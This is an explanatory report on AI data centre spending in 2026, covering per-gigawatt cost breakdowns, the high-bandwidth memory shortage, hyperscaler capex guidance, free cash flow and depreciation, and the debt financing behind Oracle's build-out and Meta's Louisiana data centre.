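# AI data centre spending and the memory chip shortage: what they mean for the pace of AI progress

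## What AI data centres are made of and how they are paid for

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. The largest draw as much electricity as a big city. Most of the money comes from a few American companies called hyperscalers, which run very large data centres and rent out computing. They are Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta, with Oracle building on a smaller scale. The first four expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI, and they are borrowing a growing share of it. The chips they buy need a special kind of memory. Three companies make it, and they cannot quickly increase production, so memory has become scarce and expensive for AI companies and for people buying phones or PCs.

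This matters for the pace of AI because better models have so far taken more computing. "Compute" means computing capacity, or the number of arithmetic operations that go into a task. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute behind the most notable AI models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

### What the computers do

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers. During training, computers run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust the numbers a little after each batch to improve its predictions. Inference means using the finished model to answer requests. The model processes and produces text in tokens, units that are often part of a word, and each token requires some arithmetic.

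Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* explains that training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, can occupy tens of thousands of processors for weeks or months. Inference used to get less attention, but the compute it needs grows with every customer. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing, told the magazine that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, they need close to a hundred times the compute. In late March 2026, some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude models found they were using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes.

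Heim prefers to divide compute into research and serving. Developers need chips for testing ideas as well as for the final training run, and he cited reports that research and development took about 60% of the total. A developer that runs short of compute has to choose between serving its current customers and developing new models.

The largest models can't be trained or run on one chip. Their lists of numbers are too long for one chip's memory, and the arithmetic would take far too long. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, calculates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to train xAI's Grok 4, even if it had enough memory. So engineers split the work over many chips, but the chips must then keep exchanging partial results, and a chip does nothing useful while it waits for data.

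Data centres pack AI chips close together in cabinets called racks, which are a little over two metres tall. The current rack from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is the Vera Rubin NVL72. According to Nvidia, it joins 72 GPUs (the company's AI chips, descended from chips that drew computer graphics) and 36 general-purpose processors, and fast networks connect the racks to one another. Nvidia's engineers treat the whole data centre as the "unit of compute".

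Because the chips are packed closely together, a rack of the previous generation uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot remove that much heat, so builders run liquid through metal plates on the chips. The racks are also so heavy that they stand on concrete slabs instead of the raised floors used in older data centres, Fortune (2026) reported.

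### Where a dollar goes

The industry measures these sites by electrical power, because power limits how many chips a site can run. One gigawatt is enough for around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Costs per gigawatt can refer to either IT power, which covers only the computing equipment, or facility power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses and is typically 1.2 to 1.4 times as much. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

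For a finer split, the best recent source is the brokerage Bernstein, whose October 2026 estimates appear in 财联社's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026), a Chinese news report. Bernstein puts a site full of Vera Rubin racks at $39.5 billion per gigawatt of total load. That is a good deal more than Epoch AI's figure, partly because Bernstein prices Nvidia's newest and dearest racks, while Epoch AI applies one cost per watt to hardware of every age. A site with OpenAI's own chip design would cost $34.6 billion. Taken as cents of each dollar, Bernstein's numbers for the Rubin site work out like this:

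| Part of the data centre | Cents per dollar |
|---|---|
| Land and buildings | 11 |
| Power equipment | 8 |
| Cooling plant | 5 |
| Other mechanical and electrical equipment | 8 |
| AI chips, without their memory | 36 |
| High-bandwidth memory beside the AI chips | 6 |
| Ordinary working memory | 8 |
| Flash storage | 2 |
| Network equipment | 11 |
| Everything else in the racks | 5 |

In Bernstein's breakdown, the building and its plant take about a third of the cost, and the racks take the other two thirds. Epoch AI's proportions are nearly the same, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction. Alphabet told investors that around 60% of its planned 2026 capital spending would go on servers and 40% on data centres and networking, according to S&P Global (2026). Counting network equipment with the building, as Alphabet does, lowers the racks' share in Bernstein's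 breakdown to 57%, close to Alphabet's figure for servers.

Much of the spending on an AI data centre becomes suppliers' profit. In autumn 2025, Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's gross profit alone accounted for about 29% of all spending on a data centre using its earlier GB200 racks (*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, 2025).

Memory makers then received only 3–4% of the total. A year later, working memory of both kinds accounts for 14%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later one includes Nvidia's mark-up and the newer rack holds more memory, but memory's share has clearly risen. The bank Morgan Stanley separately reached a similar result. It estimates that memory and storage make up about a quarter of the Rubin rack's price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*.

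All these estimates are shaky, partly because changing an assumption about one memory component can move them by billions of dollars per gigawatt. In June 2026 Bernstein expected a Rubin site to cost about $47 billion per gigawatt, according to 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. By October it had cut its assumed price for high-bandwidth memory by 36%, which lowered the estimate by roughly $1.4 billion. Assuming less flash storage in each rack lowered it by even more.

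### Processors and memory

An AI chip (or accelerator) is several pieces of silicon in one package, including the processor dies that do the arithmetic. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design these dies, which can take a year or longer, and then send the design files to a factory that prints the circuits on silicon discs called wafers, typically 300 millimetres across, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. For nearly all leading AI chips, that factory belongs to TSMC of Taiwan, which depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. The main exception is Huawei, which US export controls have cut off from TSMC and which has its chips made through a separate supply chain. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

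A processor keeps the numbers it is working on in DRAM, the fast working memory in every computer and phone. DRAM loses its contents when the power goes off, while flash storage keeps them but is much slower. In a laptop, the DRAM sits some distance from the processor, which typically reads it over 128 data lines. That is enough for a spreadsheet, but to run a language model, the chip has to fetch much of the model's long list of numbers again and again as it produces text. Its speed then depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can move between memory and processor each second.

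High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of DRAM dies stacked on top of one another and connected vertically. Each stack sits right beside the processor and has 1,024 data lines, or 2,048 in the newest generation. An AI chip carries several stacks. The storage cells work as they do in a laptop's memory, and the buyer pays extra for the stacking and wiring. In Bernstein's October figures, HBM costs about twice as much per gigabyte as the ordinary DRAM in the same rack.

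SK hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They ship the HBM stacks to TSMC, which mounts them with the processor dies on a shared silicon base. TSMC calls this step CoWoS, and the general term is advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components lists processor wafers, CoWoS and HBM as the three main bottlenecks in AI chip production, all in tight supply since 2023.

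Epoch AI also calls HBM the most expensive component of an AI chip, meaning that it costs more than any other part that goes into making the chip. The table above shows chips costing six times as much as their HBM because the 36 cents for chips is the price a hyperscaler pays Nvidia, which includes Nvidia's profit.

The shortage extends beyond HBM because AI racks also use a lot of ordinary DRAM. Each Rubin rack holds about 54 terabytes of a low-power type also used in phones and thin laptops, up from 17 in the GB200 rack. At Bernstein's prices, this memory costs more than the rack's HBM. AI data centres therefore compete with consumer electronics both for the finished memory and for the factories that could have made more of it.

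### Paying for it

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lasting assets such as buildings, servers and chips. The company pays upfront but deducts the cost from its profits over the asset's life, and each year's deduction is called depreciation. Bernstein spreads the site's $39.5 billion capex evenly over six years, which gives $6.6 billion of depreciation a year. Electricity for the site costs $1.3 billion a year, assuming a fairly high price. Most of the cost of an AI data centre is therefore fixed by the time the equipment arrives, whether or not customers use it.

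Companies have to estimate how long their equipment will last, and the answer greatly affects annual costs. Alphabet depreciates servers over six years, Amazon over five and Meta over four to five, according to an account of the Bernstein report by Cailian Press (财联社). Epoch AI calculates that owning and running a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of capital. That figure rises to $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Experience so far gives some support to both short and long estimates. Developers have stopped using a leading chip for frontier training a median of about four years after its release, but old chips are still widely used for other work.

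Free cash flow is the cash that a company's operations bring in, minus its capex. It can be low even when the business is doing well. In the year to March 2026, Amazon's operations brought in $148.5 billion, 30% more than the year before, but nearly all of it went into capex, leaving free cash flow of $1.2 billion, as The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* reported. By the second quarter of 2026, the hyperscalers' combined capex exceeded their operating cash flow, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026), though the companies remained extremely profitable. A company with negative free cash flow has to use its savings or find money elsewhere, and FactSet (2026) describes the hyperscalers turning to debt, new shares and large leases.

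These companies have promised to pay more than their capex figures show, because some obligations appear in capex only later or not at all. A purchase commitment is a contract to buy equipment, energy or capacity in the future, and the company does not yet count it as spending. A finance lease commits the company to years of payments for an asset but involves little cash at signing, so Epoch AI leaves leases out when it compares cash going out with cash coming in.

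### What could hold compute back

Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that US investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share. This growth cannot continue forever, and the practical question is which limit it will reach first.

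Free cash flow is under strain, but Epoch AI concluded in an August 2026 study of Anthropic's build-out that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier developers. The evidence that memory is the constraint is stronger, at least for the recent past. Epoch AI judged HBM to be perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025, and a Micron executive said he had not seen such a gap between demand and supply in 25 years in the industry. But the slowest step limits chip production, so easing one shortage may only expose another.

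Heim attributes the shortages to suppliers' fear of building too much. A chip factory that stands partly empty can ruin its owner, and the makers of gas turbines, which data centres need for power, had seen a decade of flat demand before AI companies asked for several times their output. Memory makers also lack clean rooms to expand into. Each of these firms has to judge whether the hyperscalers will still be buying when a new plant opens, so doubts about money can cause hardware shortages some years later.

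Knowing whether money, memory or something else can hold back the growth of compute would not settle how much AI would slow. Researchers keep finding methods that reach the same ability with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. If this continued at full speed, a chip shortage would slow AI less than it seems to. But researchers find these methods by running experiments that also need chips, so a shortage could slow algorithmic progress too.

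## Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta: capital spending in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion on capital projects between July and September 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates from the companies' results that this was 84% more than in the same months of 2025 and 22% more than in the previous quarter. He puts their spending for the whole of 2024 at about $250 billion.

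Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which uses a slightly different count, reports that hyperscalers' quarterly capex has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, reaching $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That implies about $39 billion a quarter in early 2023. Much of the growth is recent. Alphabet spent $52.5 billion in 2024, according to Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025). It spent about $91 billion in 2025 and plans to spend roughly $200 billion in 2026.

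### How the 2026 budget grew

Companies give investors a forecast of their capex for the year, called guidance, and revise it every quarter. Fitzgerald has collected the four companies' guidance since January. All amounts here are in billions of dollars:

| Company | Spent, July–September | Change in a year | 2026 guidance in January | In July | In October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | +118% | 200 | 220 | 220 |
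| Alphabet | 51.4 | +114% | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | about +30% | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | +80% | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| All four | 210 | +84% | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Most of the increase came in the first half of the year, and the total has since fallen slightly. In July, Microsoft (2026) told investors to expect about $175 billion, down from the $190 billion it had forecast in April. It had not scaled back its plans. The forecast fell because Microsoft now assumes its data centres and offices will last 25 years instead of 15, which changes how it counts leases.

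A lease that covers most of a building's life is a finance lease. Accountants treat it much like a purchase, and Microsoft includes its full value in capex when the lease begins. A 15-year lease qualifies if the building's life is 15 years. If the building's life is 25 years, the same lease covers only 60% of it and usually becomes an operating lease, which is closer to ordinary rent and stays out of capex. Microsoft will occupy the same buildings and pay the same rent, but its 2026 capex looks $15 billion smaller. Under the old rule, the October total for the four companies would be about $735–755 billion.

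Some of the guidance also looks hard to meet. Alphabet has to spend $63–73 billion between October and December to reach its range, and Meta has to spend $49–59 billion, at least 40% more than in its record third quarter. Both depend on equipment arriving before the end of December. A shipment that slipped to January would lower the 2026 total, but it would be weak evidence that the companies were building more slowly.

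### Why published totals differ

Finance leases complicate capex figures well beyond Microsoft's July revision. Between April and June, Microsoft reported $41 billion of capex but paid only $35.8 billion in cash for property and equipment, mainly because the capex figure includes $5.6 billion of new finance leases. Both figures are correct, and an industry total can use either.

Amazon's $220 billion guidance is for cash capex, while Fitzgerald's quarterly figures for Amazon include finance leases. By his count, Amazon had spent about $180 billion by the end of September. If all of that counted towards the guidance, Amazon would have only about $40 billion left for the last quarter, around half of what it spent in the third. It seems more likely that part of the $180 billion was leases, in which case the four companies could finish the year above $740 billion by Fitzgerald's count.

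Microsoft's figures are also harder to compare because its fiscal year begins in July. The quarter that ended in September 2026 was the first of its fiscal 2027. In January it had not given a forecast for the 2026 calendar year, so analysts had to make their own estimates. S&P Global (2026) put the combined projections of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft at $495 billion. Subtracting Amazon's $200 billion and the midpoint of Alphabet's range leaves about $115 billion for Microsoft, well below Fitzgerald's estimate of over $140 billion.

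Amazon's total also includes spending that has little to do with AI, such as warehouses for its online shop. Fitzgerald puts third-quarter capex at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, at $51.1 billion. That is 65% of Amazon's total, but he gives the share as over 73%, so one of his numbers must be wrong or calculated on a different basis. If the dollar figures are right, Amazon's spending outside AWS more than doubled in one quarter. It would then account for about $16 billion of the four companies' $38 billion increase, and the AI build-out would have sped up less than the full increase suggests.

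Some totals also include Oracle. Epoch AI's total of $156.1 billion for the first quarter is about $24 billion more than Fitzgerald's figures imply for the four companies, probably because it includes Oracle. Epoch AI's projection of $770 billion for 2026 is therefore not directly comparable with the companies' own figure of $720–740 billion.

### Dearer parts and late deliveries

When prices are rising, computing capacity grows more slowly than spending. Microsoft has been the clearest of the four about this. In April, it told investors that its $190 billion capital spending forecast for 2026 included about $25 billion from higher component prices. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributes the $25 billion to memory chips and other parts for AI data centres, and reports that analysts had expected total capital spending of $154.6 billion.

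Higher prices accounted for $25 billion of Microsoft's forecast, which was 13% of the total but more than a third of the increase from 2025. The forecast was 61% higher than Microsoft's 2025 spending, which implies that it spent about $118 billion that year and that the increase was $72 billion. Without the higher prices, Microsoft's capex would have grown by about 40%.

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in July that component prices were affecting everybody in much the same way. If 13% of all four companies' guidance went on higher prices, that would be about $95 billion. This estimate is rough, because the companies buy different equipment and may have agreed prices at different times. It would still exceed the whole increase in their guidance between January and July, and some of that increase may have bought no extra hardware.

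In October, Microsoft lowered its 2026 capital spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Some contracts for GPU capacity slipped into the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), a Chinese account of Business Insider's reporting. Microsoft expects its capital spending to grow faster in that period, as the delayed capacity arrives.

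The suppliers are probably specialist cloud companies that fill data centres with Nvidia chips and rent them out. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) says Microsoft is reviewing its relationships with such companies. One of them, IREN, has moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualised revenue into 2027.

None of this suggests weaker demand. Hood said in October that demand still exceeded supply, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, had grown 48% in a year. The delay affects only about 3% of Microsoft's budget for the year. Higher prices had added five times as much to the forecast as late deliveries later took away, so the shortages have so far raised Microsoft's costs more than they have held up its equipment. But Microsoft had already planned around limited supply. It warned in April that it would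 be short of capacity at least until the end of 2026, and nobody outside the company knows how much more it would have ordered if it could.

### Alphabet's third quarter

Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, even though its operating income, the profit before items such as tax and investment gains, rose 30% to $40.6 billion. Its operations brought in $42.3 billion of cash, but it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that capital spending was 40% of revenue, up from 23% a year earlier.

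Cash from operations had fallen by 13%, even though profit from the business had grown. This was partly because Alphabet now sells computers built around TPUs, its own AI chips, to other companies. It has to build them before it can sell them, and it put $3.2 billion into inventory during the quarter. Customers also owed it $3.9 billion more than at the end of June.

Alphabet also paid $5.2 billion to settle a European fine over its Android phone software, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Without the fine and the new inventory, free cash flow would have been about minus $0.7 billion.

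The $9.1 billion therefore makes the quarter look worse than the underlying business was. But free cash flow was also negative in the previous quarter, and Alphabet's guidance implies that it will spend $12–22 billion more in the fourth quarter than in the third. Alphabet covered the gap by issuing $28.7 billion of debt and $12.4 billion of new shares, and it bought back no stock.

Alphabet has also promised to pay far more than it has spent so far. At the end of September it had $924 billion of purchase commitments for chips, servers, electricity and video rights. That is more than four and a half times its planned capex for 2026, though the payments stretch beyond 2031. It reported a further $152 billion for "pre-commencement leases and other obligations" on its call with investors. According to Rijo, $130.5 billion of this is for data centre and energy leases that have not yet begun. Neither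 the purchase commitments nor the $152 billion currently counts as capex.

Rijo also reports a third kind of promise, Alphabet's guarantees of $98.5 billion in payments by other firms for data centres and power equipment. If a tenant stops paying for one of these data centres, Alphabet may have to pay instead. It might never have to, but the risk would be highest during a slump in AI, when Alphabet's own income from AI would also be under pressure.

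Customers have signed contracts that should bring Alphabet $567.7 billion of revenue. This backlog is smaller than Alphabet's own commitments, but it leaves out most advertising, still a large source of its revenue, because advertisers don't buy years ahead.

The commitments affect how quickly companies could stop spending. When an analyst asked Hood in July how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had overbuilt, she said that processors were the largest cost and had fairly short lead times, so the company could slow its purchases if demand changed. It could also delay building work or leave parts of a building empty for longer. This is a reasonable answer for Microsoft's own orders, but a company that has signed long contracts has less freedom. How much less depends on the cancellation terms, which a single total for purchase commitments does not show.

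### Free cash flow at the other three

Amazon's free cash flow has fallen even faster. It was still barely positive in the year to March 2026, but was minus $42.4 billion in the year to September, compared with plus $14.8 billion a year earlier, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Meta's free cash flow also turned negative in the third quarter. Meta (2026) reported that its operating profit fell by 37% to $13.0 billion, though legal settlements contributed to this as well as AI spending.

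Microsoft is the exception, with free cash flow of $18.6 billion between July and September after its operations brought in $58 billion, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. It expects free cash flow to stay positive through June 2027. Finance leases help, because free cash flow subtracts only the cash a company pays for equipment. If Microsoft had paid cash for all its capex in the quarter, its free cash flow would have been about $13 billion.

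Together, the four companies had $62.4 billion of free cash flow in the year to September, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Most of the surplus cash that had paid for the build-out is gone, though the companies have not run out of money.

Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% the day after its results, and Amazon's by about 7%, while Microsoft's rose. The falls seem to have been partly a reaction to spending, but Alphabet and Amazon had also missed analysts' forecasts for revenue and profit, and growth in Google's search business had slowed.

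### How long AI chips stay useful

Alphabet said about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to last six years. The other 35% went on data centres, whose parts last seven to 40 years.

Suppose that this split applies to the full $51.4 billion and that the buildings last 20 years on average. The servers and networks cost $33.4 billion, or $5.6 billion a year over six years. The buildings cost $18 billion, or $0.9 billion a year. One quarter of spending therefore adds about $6.5 billion to Alphabet's annual depreciation. The result depends heavily on how long the servers last:

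| Life of servers and networks | Added cost per year |
|---|---|
| 6 years | $6.5 billion |
| 5 years | $7.6 billion |
| 4 years | $9.2 billion |
| 3 years | $12.0 billion |

The life of the buildings matters much less. Even if they lasted only seven years, they would cost $2.6 billion a year.

Alphabet's depreciation in the quarter was $8.4 billion, up 49% from a year earlier, while its capex more than doubled. Depreciation lags because it spreads the cost of equipment over years and begins only once the equipment is in use. So even if Alphabet stopped increasing its spending, its depreciation would keep rising for some time.

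AI chips may have a short useful life because newer chips do more work for the same money, which gives developers a reason to move frontier training off a leading chip after about four years. Microsoft calculates that Maia 200, its own AI chip, delivers 30% better performance per dollar than the latest hardware it buys from others. The hyperscalers disagree about how long their equipment lasts. Amazon and Meta told investors that, from January 2025, Amazon shortened the useful life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, while Meta lengthened that of most of its own to five and a half.

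Limited electricity can also be a reason to retire working chips. A site with a fixed power supply can run only so many racks, and every old rack uses power that a newer one could use to do more computing. If electricity is scarcer than chips, replacing old chips early can make sense.

The argument for a longer life is that old chips remain useful after frontier training moves to newer ones. Their owners have already paid for them, so keeping them running mostly costs electricity and upkeep, and on Bernstein's figures electricity costs only about a fifth as much as depreciation. An owner would keep running the equipment even if its revenue fell to a fraction of what a new rack earns, unless better equipment needed the space and power.

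Software can also extend a chip's useful life. Microsoft said in July that it had quadrupled the throughput of the computers running Copilot, its AI assistant, since the start of the year. It attributed the gain to work on software as well as chips and systems, so some of it may have come from newer hardware.

Companies' accounting decisions are weaker evidence. Hudson Labs lists several firms that have lengthened the assumed lives of their servers, including the cloud provider DigitalOcean, from five years to six, and the security company Zscaler, from four to five. Their machines may have been lasting longer, but assuming a longer life also raises reported profit immediately. Neither company's servers are a good proxy for a hyperscaler's racks of AI chips.

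Part of this disagreement comes from confusing how long a chip runs with when it earns its money. A chip may run for six years and still earn most of its money in the first three. Alphabet spreads the cost evenly, which fits a chip whose earnings hold up well but overstates profit in the early years if rental prices fall quickly. Evidence that old chips are still running shows only that six years is possible, and showing that even depreciation is right would require data on what those chips earn at each age.

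The current shortage makes this harder to judge. Hood cited prices for immediately available hardware as a sign that demand was exceeding supply. In such a market, customers will pay for older chips because they can't get enough new ones, so six years looks defensible for now. It would look much less defensible if chip production caught up with demand and customers could easily get new chips instead.

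If Alphabet spends $200 billion in 2026 and 65% goes on servers and networks, annual depreciation would be about $22 billion higher if that equipment lasted three years instead of six. Alphabet earned nearly twice that in operating income in a single quarter, so it could absorb the loss on one year's purchases. But each further year of heavy spending would add the same amount or more, and a company with smaller profits would be much less able to absorb these losses.

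### Plans for 2027

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft expect to increase capital spending again. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more in 2027", Alphabet says its capex will "increase significantly", and Microsoft says its capex will grow in its fiscal year to June 2027. Meta's spending plans are less clear, but its agreements to rent large data centres in Texas from 2028 and Louisiana from 2029 show that it plans to add capacity. It also expects Muse, its AI agent, to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which could let Meta serve many more people with the same computers.

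Fitzgerald thinks the four are likely to spend $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI also projects over $1 trillion, by extending the trend since 2023. The same method projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and the companies it counts spent $156.1 billion. But one accurate quarter is weak evidence that the method is reliable, and the trend began when the companies could pay for all their capital spending from their own cash.

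Spending a trillion dollars would mean slower growth, because that is about 37% more than the midpoint of the four companies' 2026 guidance, whereas their third-quarter spending rose 84% from a year earlier. Four quarters of spending at the latest quarter's level would already total $840 billion.

How much computing capacity the money adds depends partly on component prices and partly on how long existing chips last, since some spending has to replace old equipment. If servers lasted only three years, the four companies would have to replace their 2024 purchases in 2027. Assuming that 65% of their capex went on servers and networks in 2024 too, this equipment cost about $160 billion. Replacing it at the same price would take roughly a sixth of a $1 trillion budget, though the true share would probably be smaller because newer hardware can do the same work for less money. If servers lasted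 six years, the companies would instead be replacing what they bought in 2021, before the AI boom began.

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but that Amazon would miss the opportunity if it did. "We can fund this plan," he said. Amazon's free cash flow is minus $42.4 billion, so it will need outside funding unless its operations start to bring in much more cash.

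## Oracle's bonds and Meta's Louisiana data centre: two ways of borrowing

The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, estimates that the largest cloud companies are on course to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026 to pay for AI, over twice as much as in 2025 (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The company pays interest every year and repays the loan by a fixed date.

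Agencies such as S&P and Moody's grade how likely a borrower is to repay. S&P's scale runs from AAA down through AA, A and BBB, with a plus or minus for finer steps. Debt rated BBB- or higher is investment grade, and anything lower is high-yield, or junk. Many pension funds and insurers can hold little or no junk, so a company that falls below BBB- loses a large group of lenders at once.

The $305 billion is about 8% of the bonds that investment-grade companies worldwide will sell this year, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). In the dollar market, the four hyperscalers and Oracle owed only 3% of outstanding investment-grade debt at the end of 2025 but sold over 15% of the new debt between January and early May, according to the July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The six largest American banks,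 traditionally the biggest borrowers in this market, usually sell a combined $150–170 billion of comparable bonds a year.

Most of the debt behind AI data centres runs for more than ten years, which suits pension funds and insurers because they have payments to make far in the future. In July the Bank of England found that spreads, the extra yield that bonds pay over government debt, were still narrow across the dollar market despite all the new bonds. But government yields have since risen, and in several rich countries they are close to their highest in two decades, according to the November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Even a company with a narrow spread therefore now pays more to borrow. The Bank thinks demand for capital from AI may itself be pushing interest rates up.

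### Oracle borrows against its customers' contracts

Oracle made its name in database software and now builds data centres that AI developers rent. Customers have signed contracts that should bring it $664 billion, and about 45% of this, roughly $300 billion, depends on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. These figures come from *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), a very critical analysis of Oracle. The company has $135 billion of debt and another $300 billion of binding leases and equipment contracts.

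Oracle has to build data centres before its customers pay, so its debt grows before its revenue. Its free cash flow was already negative in July, when S&P cut its rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. S&P said it had repeatedly underestimated how much Oracle needed to spend upfront on AI, according to 赵's *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*, a Chinese report on the company's bonds. The agency also named OpenAI as a credit risk.

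Investors can insure against a borrower's default by buying a credit default swap, for which they pay a yearly premium. Traders quote the premium in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. In November 2025, five years of insurance on Oracle's debt cost under 60 basis points a year. It cost 198 in July 2026 and about 300 in mid-November. On 4 December it reached a record 384.87, after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. At that price, insuring $10 million of Oracle's bonds costs about $385,000 a year.

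The premium gives a rough idea of how likely investors think a default is. Traders commonly assume that lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, so a premium of 3.85% a year covers the expected loss if the chance of default is about 6.4% a year. Over five years, that adds up to a little over a quarter. A year earlier, the same calculation gave about 5%. These figures probably overstate the chance of default, because sellers of insurance want to be paid for taking on risk as well as for expected losses. Oracle's own lenders may also be buying insurance to limit their exposure to one company, which raises the price. Even so, the increase over the year probably reflects greater concern about default.

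Oracle's bonds due in 2031 now yield 8.47%, which is roughly what Oracle would have to offer on new bonds. Borrowing another $10 billion at that rate would cost $847 million a year. The higher yield doesn't raise the interest on Oracle's existing debt, because the payments on most bonds are fixed. A company that has finished building could wait for rates to fall, but Oracle still has to pay for most of its $300 billion of leases and equipment contracts.

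A further downgrade would make Oracle's bonds junk. In July, Oracle had about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's main index of investment-grade American companies, more than any other company outside finance. Funds that follow the index would then have to sell them, and the market for junk bonds is much smaller. Dubitsky argues that the downgrade is overdue and that Oracle's rating should be six steps lower. He calculates that its debt is 9.3 times its earnings, and he considers about three times acceptable for an investment-grade company.

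Much of the disagreement is about the $300 billion of leases and equipment contracts. Adding them to Oracle's debt more than triples what it owes. But the contracts are for data centres that customers have agreed to rent, so it would be unfair to count the full cost and ignore the revenue. Oracle's debts look heavy but manageable if OpenAI pays. If OpenAI can't, Oracle will have to find other tenants for some very large data centres. That might be easy during a shortage of compute, but OpenAI would be most likely to run out of money in a slump, when few other companies would want the space.

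Lenders to individual Oracle sites already seem worried. Dubitsky reports that an $18 billion loan for a data centre in New Mexico has traded at 90 cents on the dollar, so a lender who sold at that price would lose about a tenth.

Alphabet also has negative free cash flow and large commitments, but its lenders have more reason to expect repayment. In the third quarter, its operations generated cash equal to nearly a third of Oracle's debt. Most of its money still comes from advertisers, who would keep paying if an AI developer went bankrupt. Alphabet can also sell shares to raise money it never has to repay. It raised just under $85 billion that way between April and June, according to the Bank of England. Oracle could try this too, but its shares fell 7.8% on the day its insurance premium reached the record, and at a lower share price it has to sell more of the company to raise the same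 amount.

### Meta's Louisiana data centre

In October 2025 Meta arranged for a separate company to borrow most of the money for Hyperion, its Louisiana data centre, although Meta could have paid for it with ordinary bonds.

Meta (2025) announced that funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, would own 80% of a joint venture that builds the site, while Meta would own 20%. The $27 billion budget covers the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections, but not the AI chips. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* gives the size of the campus as 2.064 gigawatts. The budget is therefore about $13 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's estimate of $12 billion for construction alone. At Epoch AI's prices, the servers and network equipment would cost about another $50 billion, so the budget covers only about a third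 of the cost of a working data centre.

Blue Owl raised most of its share through Beignet Investor, a company that exists only for this project. Beignet sold $27.3 billion of bonds that mature in 2049 and pay 6.58% interest. Funds managed by PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond investors, bought the majority, according to Clifford Chance (2025), a law firm that advised them. Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet* (2025) reported that BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, bought more than $3 billion.

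The bonds raised more than $21.6 billion, Blue Owl's 80% share of the budget. Part of the extra money probably pays interest during construction. Beignet owes about $1.8 billion in interest a year, but Meta's lease doesn't begin until June 2029.

According to the investment blogger findvalue23 in *Study*, Meta's lease covers the whole campus and lets it stay for five periods of four years each. If construction runs late, Meta must still start paying the full rent, though it gets credits back later. If building costs exceed the budget, the owners would share the first $1.35 billion of the overrun, and Meta would pay everything above that point, which is 105% of the budget.

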